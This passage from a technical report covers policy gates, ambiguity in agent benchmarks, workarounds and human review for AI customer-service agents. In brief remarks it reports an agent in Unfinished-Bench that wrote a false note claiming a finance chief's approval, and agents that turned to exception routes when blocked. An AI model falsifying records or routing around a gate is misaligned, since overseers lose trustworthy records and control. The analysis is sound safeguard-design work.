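Ambiguity matters less where the software permits only one reading. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (September 2026), Cao audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench for points on which a competent employee could defend more than one action. He found 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. He then examined 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, four per model on each task.

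Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a point that the manual leaves ambiguous or doesn't cover. The models passed 37% of runs on those tasks and 51% on the other airline tasks. The difference was 32 percentage points for GPT-5 and about five for the other two models. No retail task depended on such a point. One ambiguity in the retail manual is whether a customer can cancel an order after changing its items, but changing the items moves the order out of the "pending" status, and the tools then reject any further change.

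The size of the airline effect is uncertain because the group has only seven tasks. Cao also confirmed a task as affected only if at least one run had failed, which by itself would lower the group's average. The individual tasks are better evidence. One clause offers compensation for a delay "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. Agents treated the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld the compensation. The benchmark scored paying it as correct, so agents passed 1 of 24 runs on the two tasks involving this clause.

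Choi and colleagues use one of these two tasks, but they treat the benchmark's answer as the airline's true requirement and the clause as a drafting mistake. Cao considers both readings defensible. The policy cannot show which view is right, because that depends on what the airline wanted, and the airline is fictional. Any study that tests a gate against this benchmark's expected answers also adopts the benchmark's reading.

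A later version, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. In two of them, passengers hold the cheapest tickets, which don't allow flight changes. The policy allows upgrades to a better cabin and allows holders of better tickets to change flights, but it has no rule about upgrading in order to change flights. τ³-bench permits this in one task and forbids it in the other. Adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both tasks and any later case of the same kind.

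### Learning the intended policy from corrections

Choi and colleagues try to find ambiguous sentences in manuals automatically. In PolicyBank, published in April 2026, a tester runs the agent before deployment and explains what it should have done. A second model compares the explanation with the run and revises a memory that lists when and under what conditions the agent may use each tool. The agent consults this memory in later cases.

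To test it, they took τ-bench tasks on which the written policy and the expected answer disagreed, and wrote three variants of each: a simpler one, one with a different customer and one with added complications. There were 21 variants for the airline and 9 for retail. The table shows the share of single runs that Gemini 3 Pro passed on the airline variants, and the share of variants it passed in all four of its runs:

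| What the agent had | One run | All four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PolicyBank, told only pass or fail | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| PolicyBank, with explanations | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Clarifications written by people | 0.90 | 0.87 |

On single runs, PolicyBank raised the score from 0.01 to 0.74, closing 82% of the gap to the 0.90 achieved with human clarifications. It closed only 55% of the gap when all four runs had to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's single-run score rose from 0.30 to 0.72.

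Most of the improvement came from explanations supplied by someone who already knew the right answer. PolicyBank therefore saves the work of finding and rewording the faulty clause, but the tester still has to decide what the airline wants. Each variant also came directly after the task that produced the correction, so the problem was easier to recognise than it would be months later.

A correction can go too far. The airline's policy allowed an insured passenger a full refund for health or weather reasons. After a tester explained that another reason should also have counted, the memory became so broad that the agent cancelled a booking for a passenger who had chosen not to travel. The next correction separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. This happened in testing, but a live agent would already have paid the refund. A company should have someone approve each revision and then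 update the gate to match, or the gate will keep blocking actions that the revised memory allows.

### What to do when the manual has no answer

However well the shop revises its manual, some requests will fall outside it. There are four possible defaults, and each produces its own errors:

| Default | Errors | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Refuses refunds that the shop would have wanted to pay | Mainly customers in unusual situations |
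| Permit | Pays people who have no claim | The shop, or the account holder whose money went to someone else |
| Ask a person | Delays, and some wrong decisions | The customer who waits, and the shop that pays for the time |
| Let the model interpret | Both wrong refusals and wrong payments, with like cases treated differently | Customers who get the worse answer, and the shop if people learn to try again |

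Forbidding is the usual choice for payments, because the shop can still pay the sister next week but may never recover €60 from a stranger. But its errors fall mostly on people the manual's writers didn't have in mind, such as gift recipients and the relatives of customers who have died. Forbidding also can't settle a conflict between clauses. If one clause requires a refund for a faulty sale item and another prohibits it, refusing the refund breaks the first.

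Permitting an action makes sense when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. For example, the agent could send the sister a new lamp at the original delivery address. Neither of the analysts' formulas forbids this, and a stranger with a packing slip would gain nothing from it. It is often better to look for an action that every reasonable reading allows than to choose between the readings.

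If the agent interprets the manual, its decisions can depend on things that should be irrelevant. In Borkakoty and colleagues' tests, agents with a "direct" personality refused refunds more often than "very helpful" ones. A shop that changes its agent's tone may therefore change its refund policy without meaning to. Anxious and outgoing customers also did slightly better than agreeable ones, although the correlations were very small (at most 0.11). Customers can also exploit inconsistent decisions by asking repeatedly. If an agent approves a doubtful claim 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a customer who tries up to three times has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of approval.

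Asking a person is the best default for a payment that the manual doesn't cover, but the system has to detect such cases first. The agent can't be relied on to do this. Every request in DRIP-R was ambiguous, but the four models passed only 16% of the conversations to a person. For an ambiguity that the shop already knows about, the gate can run both formulas and hold the call when they give different results. For other cases, the identity check could return "account holder", "recipient" or "other", and the gate could hold every payment marked "other".

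The employee who receives the case has the same manual as the agent, so two employees may well decide differently, as the annotators did. The shop should therefore add a sentence to the manual and change the formula after each decision. If it records only that the sister got her €60, another employee may refuse the next gift recipient, and the log will then contain two conflicting decisions and no rule for later cases.

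## Work that departs from the written process

A manual can answer every question about refunds and still describe work that nobody does. The fifth premise requires rules that allow what the work needs, and employees often rely on steps that even a clear procedure leaves out or forbids. An agent behind a gate can't take those steps unless somebody has allowed for them. Departures from a procedure include:

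- **Workarounds.** Something blocks the procedure, so an employee deliberately takes another route to the same goal. Mistakes and fraud don't count.
- **Exceptions.** The circumstances of a case justify a departure that the process model doesn't cover, often because its designers wanted to keep it simple. For example, an invoice normally needs a purchase order, but a tax payment never has one.
- **Drift.** The way people work changes gradually while the written procedure stays the same. It takes years of records to measure this. van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, tracked ten workarounds through 13 years of data from a university hospital.

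### What nurses do instead

Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, identified 51 workarounds in five Dutch healthcare organisations through interviews and observation. They then looked for eight of them in the records of a sixth hospital and found them all. Four of the eight were:

| What differs | Official procedure | What nurses did | Reason nurses gave |
|---|---|---|---|
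| Order | Screen patients for malnutrition after admission | Screened them after arrival but before admission | It is more efficient |
| Time | Measure vital signs before 9 a.m. and enter them at once | Measured on time, but entered the results later | Time pressure and too few portable computers |
| Data | Order a dietician if the malnutrition score is 3 or more | Ordered one for a lower score | Patients who need tube feeding can score low |
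| Person | Place a one-time medication order only in an emergency | Placed such orders at other times | The doctor was away or wouldn't enter the prescription |

A strict check would count all four as deviations, although early screening has no obvious drawback. Beerepoot and colleagues warn that such checks can give a harmful picture of the work. A program that looks only for screenings after admission would report patients as unscreened even if a nurse had screened them hours earlier.

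The medication orders are harder to judge. The records don't show whether a particular order was an emergency, so the researchers compared each ward's share of one-time orders with a threshold. An unusually high share suggests that a ward uses the emergency route routinely, but doesn't show which orders were improper.

At a university hospital in Utrecht, researchers searched for workarounds without a list of known ones. They ranked about a week's cases from the emergency room and a ward by how unusual they were, for instance in duration or the number of staff involved. One doctor from each department then explained the most unusual cases. Their explanations revealed 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency room and four on the ward. The method may well have missed others, since a workaround that everybody uses doesn't look unusual.

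Strict enforcement can make records inaccurate, as it did in one emergency room. The software required certain checks before a patient could leave, such as a pain score, even for someone who had come in with breathing trouble. When the department was busy, staff sent patients home without the checks and listed them as elsewhere in the hospital until somebody had time to fill in the forms. The records could therefore show patients as still in the hospital days after they had gone home.

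The shop could cause the same problem if its gate requires `check_return` while the warehouse scanner is broken, because employees would be tempted to record checks that nobody made. Agents may also do this, like the model in Unfinished-Bench that added a false note about the finance chief's approval. A rule with no legitimate way around it can therefore lead employees and agents to falsify the events that the gate relies on.

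### Which departures are worth keeping

A conformance score measures how far a trace departs from the model, but the shop also needs to decide whether the departure was a good idea. Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, divide this decision into five steps. Suppose an analyst applies them to 40 cases in which the agent paid a refund before looking up the order:

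1. **Is the record wrong?** Perhaps the look-up came first and the order system logged it late. The analyst can then discard the alarm.
2. **Is the model wrong or out of date?** If so, the shop corrects the model.
3. **Do the type of case or events outside the shop's control justify the departure?** If so, it is an exception, and the shop can decide whether to add it to the model.
4. **What effect do all the similar cases have together?** The analyst considers compliance, the outcome, performance and how predictable the process remains. If the overall effect is neutral, the shop ignores the departure.
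5. **Is a response worth its cost?** If so, the shop adopts a beneficial departure as standard or prevents a harmful one.

After interviewing practitioners, Grohs and colleagues left the employee's or agent's intentions out of these steps, because someone who means well may not foresee the consequences.

Eight experienced analysts tried the framework on invented cases and reported no missing categories. The researchers collected the analysts' opinions but didn't test whether their verdicts were correct. The hardest part of step 4 is how to weigh a departure that saves time but breaks a rule, and the researchers leave that for future work.

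An organisation can also remove the reason for a workaround. *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore* (Beerepoot and van de Weerd, 2018) includes redesign among its four responses. For example, buying more portable computers would probably improve the vital signs record more than reminding the nurses again.

### The argument from work-to-rule strikes

The political scientist James C. Scott makes a broader case against strict enforcement in *Two Cheers for Anarchism*. When Paris taxi drivers had a dispute with the city, they would all start obeying every traffic regulation, which brought traffic to a halt. At the machinery maker Caterpillar, workers pressured the company by giving up the faster methods they had worked out themselves and following the engineers' official procedures. Scott concludes that a formal order depends on informal practices that it does not recognise and cannot create.

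Suchman (1983), who studied an accounts payable procedure, makes a related point: working out what an office procedure means in a particular case is part of carrying it out. Applied to agents, the argument goes like this:

1. Written processes leave out steps that the work needs.
2. Employees get the work done by taking those steps anyway.
3. A gate prevents an agent from doing the same.
4. An agent held strictly to the written process will therefore leave work undone.

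The hospital evidence shows that written processes leave out necessary steps, since a patient who needs tube feeding needs a dietician regardless of their score. But how much they leave out depends on the work. Scott grants that central control can be impressive where a company builds the setting for a single purpose, as in a McDonald's kitchen. That describes the shop's payment system, but not a customer's account of what went wrong with a gift.

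Some departures get the work done by removing a protection. In Dutch hospitals, two nurses are supposed to check the dose of certain medicines, but sometimes one nurse registers both checks. The patient gets the medicine sooner, but a mistake by that nurse is more likely to go unnoticed.

The strikes are also weaker evidence against a gate than they seem, because they show what happens when people follow all the rules at once. A shop can strictly enforce a few rules about money and treat the rest of its manual as guidance.

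The best reply to the argument is that a gate can hold a call instead of refusing it. A person then decides whether the agent may take the unlisted step, and the trace records the decision. The customer may wait longer but still gets the refund, and the shop learns about a gap in its rules that it might otherwise have missed for years. This works only if departures are fairly rare, because each one has to wait for a person. Paris taxi drivers, for example, would still bring traffic to a stop if they had to phone a dispatcher before each infringement.

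### When most alarms are false

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 cases. In 3% of them, the work needs a legitimate step that the specification doesn't list, and in another 0.5% the agent attempts a real breach. These percentages are invented for illustration. The gate holds every such call for review:

| Reason for the alarm | Cases | Share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate unlisted step | 300 | 86% |
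| Real breach | 50 | 14% |
| Total | 350 | 100% |

The gate has caught every breach, but six out of seven alarms are for actions the shop would want the agent to take. A reviewer who keeps approving harmless requests may stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

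If the shop's reviewers did as badly, they would stop about 7 of the 50 breaches and approve the rest, while 300 customers with legitimate cases waited for an answer.

The shop would probably do better than that. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, whereas refund reviewers are paid to look for problems, and one in seven of their alarms would be real. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people do refuse some requests, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

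The shop can also reduce false alarms by adding the most common unlisted steps to its specification. If these steps cover 240 of the 300 legitimate cases, reviewers get 110 alarms, of which 45% are breaches.

### Four kinds of flexibility

Schonenberg, Mans and colleagues, in *Process Flexibility*, describe four ways for a process to accommodate variation. For the shop's agent, they would mean:

| Kind of flexibility | How it works | Example in the shop |
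|---|---|---|
| By design | The model includes alternative routes from the start | The agent may do the three checks in any order |
| By deviation | One case departs from the model, which stays the same | A manager lets one refund go ahead without `check_return` |
| By underspecification | The model has a placeholder that somebody fills in during the case | The agent chooses how to investigate a missing parcel |
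| By change | Somebody changes the model, and open cases may move to the new version | The shop adds gift recipients to the identity rule |

Flexibility by design is best for steps the shop can foresee, and the gate needs no new features to support it. But an agent that has misunderstood the case can also take any route the shop adds.

With flexibility by deviation, it matters who may set a rule aside. Declare distinguishes mandatory constraints, which its software enforces, from optional ones, which users may violate. If the agent can set a rule aside, the rule is only advice. Moving a case back to an earlier step also doesn't undo what has happened since. Schonenberg and colleagues give the example of a letter that has already been sent, and a refund would be even harder to recover.

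A placeholder can be filled with an existing procedure or a new one. Schonenberg and colleagues thought only highly skilled people could write a new procedure from scratch. Language models can now draft one in seconds, so this kind of flexibility makes the most use of an agent's abilities. The shop's other rules should still apply inside the placeholder. An agent investigating a missing parcel, for example, could choose how to contact the courier but couldn't pay a large refund without approval.

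A program can also work out how to recover from an unexpected event. Marrella (2013), in *SmartPM*, notes that conventional systems handle the exceptions their designers foresaw, while adaptive ones need an expert to change the running case. His system compares the actual situation with the expected one and searches for a series of known tasks that would remove the difference. If a bank returned a refund because the account was closed, such a planner might find that the agent should ask for new account details and pay again. A thief could use the same plan to redirect the refund, so the gate would still have to require a fraud check. Marrella designed the system for emergencies, where minutes can save lives, whereas a shop can usually wait for a person to handle the problem.

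### Who decides

Not every departure needs the same reviewer. The shop could use four levels:

| Level | Type of call | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Easy to reverse and moves no money | The agent goes ahead, and employees check a sample later |
| Employee | An unlisted step that costs up to €100 | Any trained employee decides |
| Manager | A larger sum, or money for someone other than the account holder | A named manager decides |
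| Refuse | Breaks a fixed rule, such as a large refund without approval | No reviewer can release the call |

The agent can help choose the level, but it shouldn't have the final say. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, let the model propose a level and have a program calculate the minimum that policy requires. The system uses the stricter of the two:

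final level = max(model's proposal, policy minimum)

The test covered 166 profiles of new employees, 43 of whom needed a person's approval under company policy. On its own, the small model Qwen2.5 recognised elevated risk but sent none of the 43 to a person. Llama 3.1 sent all 43, along with others who didn't need approval. With the policy minimum in place, both models sent all 43. This result follows from the formula as long as the policy and the data are correct.

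The formula can only raise the level, so it doesn't stop a model like Llama 3.1 from escalating too often, and each unnecessary escalation gives reviewers another false alarm. The shop could track how often reviewers approve each kind of request and stop escalating those that could do little harm and are nearly always approved.

Repeated blocks should also lead to a handover to a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A similar limit would have stopped the agent that DynaGuard blocked 50 times in a row.

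### Exceptions that expire

The hospital's one-time medication order was meant for emergencies, but some nurses began using it whenever a doctor was unavailable. An exception like this can become normal practice if nothing limits its use.

Suppose the warehouse scanner fails, so nobody can confirm returns. Dana, who manages refunds, suspends the return check for 48 hours for refunds of up to €100. The labelling step records this as `suspend_check`(*Dana*), and the rule for small refunds becomes:

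G ∀*o*. (`refund_small`(*o*) → (ONCE `check_return`(*o*) ∨ ∃*p*. ONCE[0, 48h] `suspend_check`(*p*)))

After 48 hours the gate requires the return check again, even if no one remembers the exception. Large refunds need the check even during those 48 hours. The record also shows who is responsible for every refund paid without the check.

Only the approval system should be able to create a `suspend_check` event, and only after confirming that Dana has the authority. The agent shouldn't have a tool for creating one, because the agents in Unfinished-Bench often turned to an exception route when the normal one was blocked. If Dana has to renew the exception three weeks in a row, the shop should repair the scanner or change the rule.

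### Changing the rules while cases are open

Suppose the shop lowers its approval limit from €100 to €50 at noon on Monday, when hundreds of cases are open. Schonenberg and colleagues list four strategies for such cases:

| Strategy | What happens to an open case | Difficulty for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The case ends | The customer has to start again |
| Restart | The case begins again under the new rules | The agent may pay a refund twice |
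| Proceed | The case continues under the old rules | The old limit applies until the last of these cases closes |
| Transfer | The case continues from the corresponding point under the new rules | The case may already have broken them |

Declare combines the last two. It moves a case to the new rules if the trace so far doesn't violate them, and otherwise lets the case finish under the old ones. For example, a case in which the agent has only looked up the order would move to the €50 limit, while one in which it has already paid €80 without approval would finish under the old limit. A program can make this decision for the shop's state machine by replaying each open trace through the new version.

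Even if a case has followed the new rules so far, the agent may have no guaranteed way to finish it. The shop should therefore transfer a case only if a shield for the new rules marks its current state as safe.

Letting open cases proceed under the old rule is a bad choice if that rule was dangerous. If the shop lowered the limit because thieves were claiming €90 refunds, the open cases may be the ones it needs to stop. It should then apply the new limit to every payment not yet made and have employees review the cases that have already exceeded it.

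Pacella and colleagues keep each version of the policy outside the prompt, so a new version applies from the next decision without retraining the model. The shop should also record which version applied to each payment. Otherwise, if the refund limit drops below €80 on Monday afternoon, an auditor who applies the new limit to an €80 refund from that morning will wrongly report a breach.

The change must also reach the agent. If the agent read the old limit earlier in a conversation, it may have promised to pay a customer €80 that day, and the gate will hold the payment until somebody approves it.
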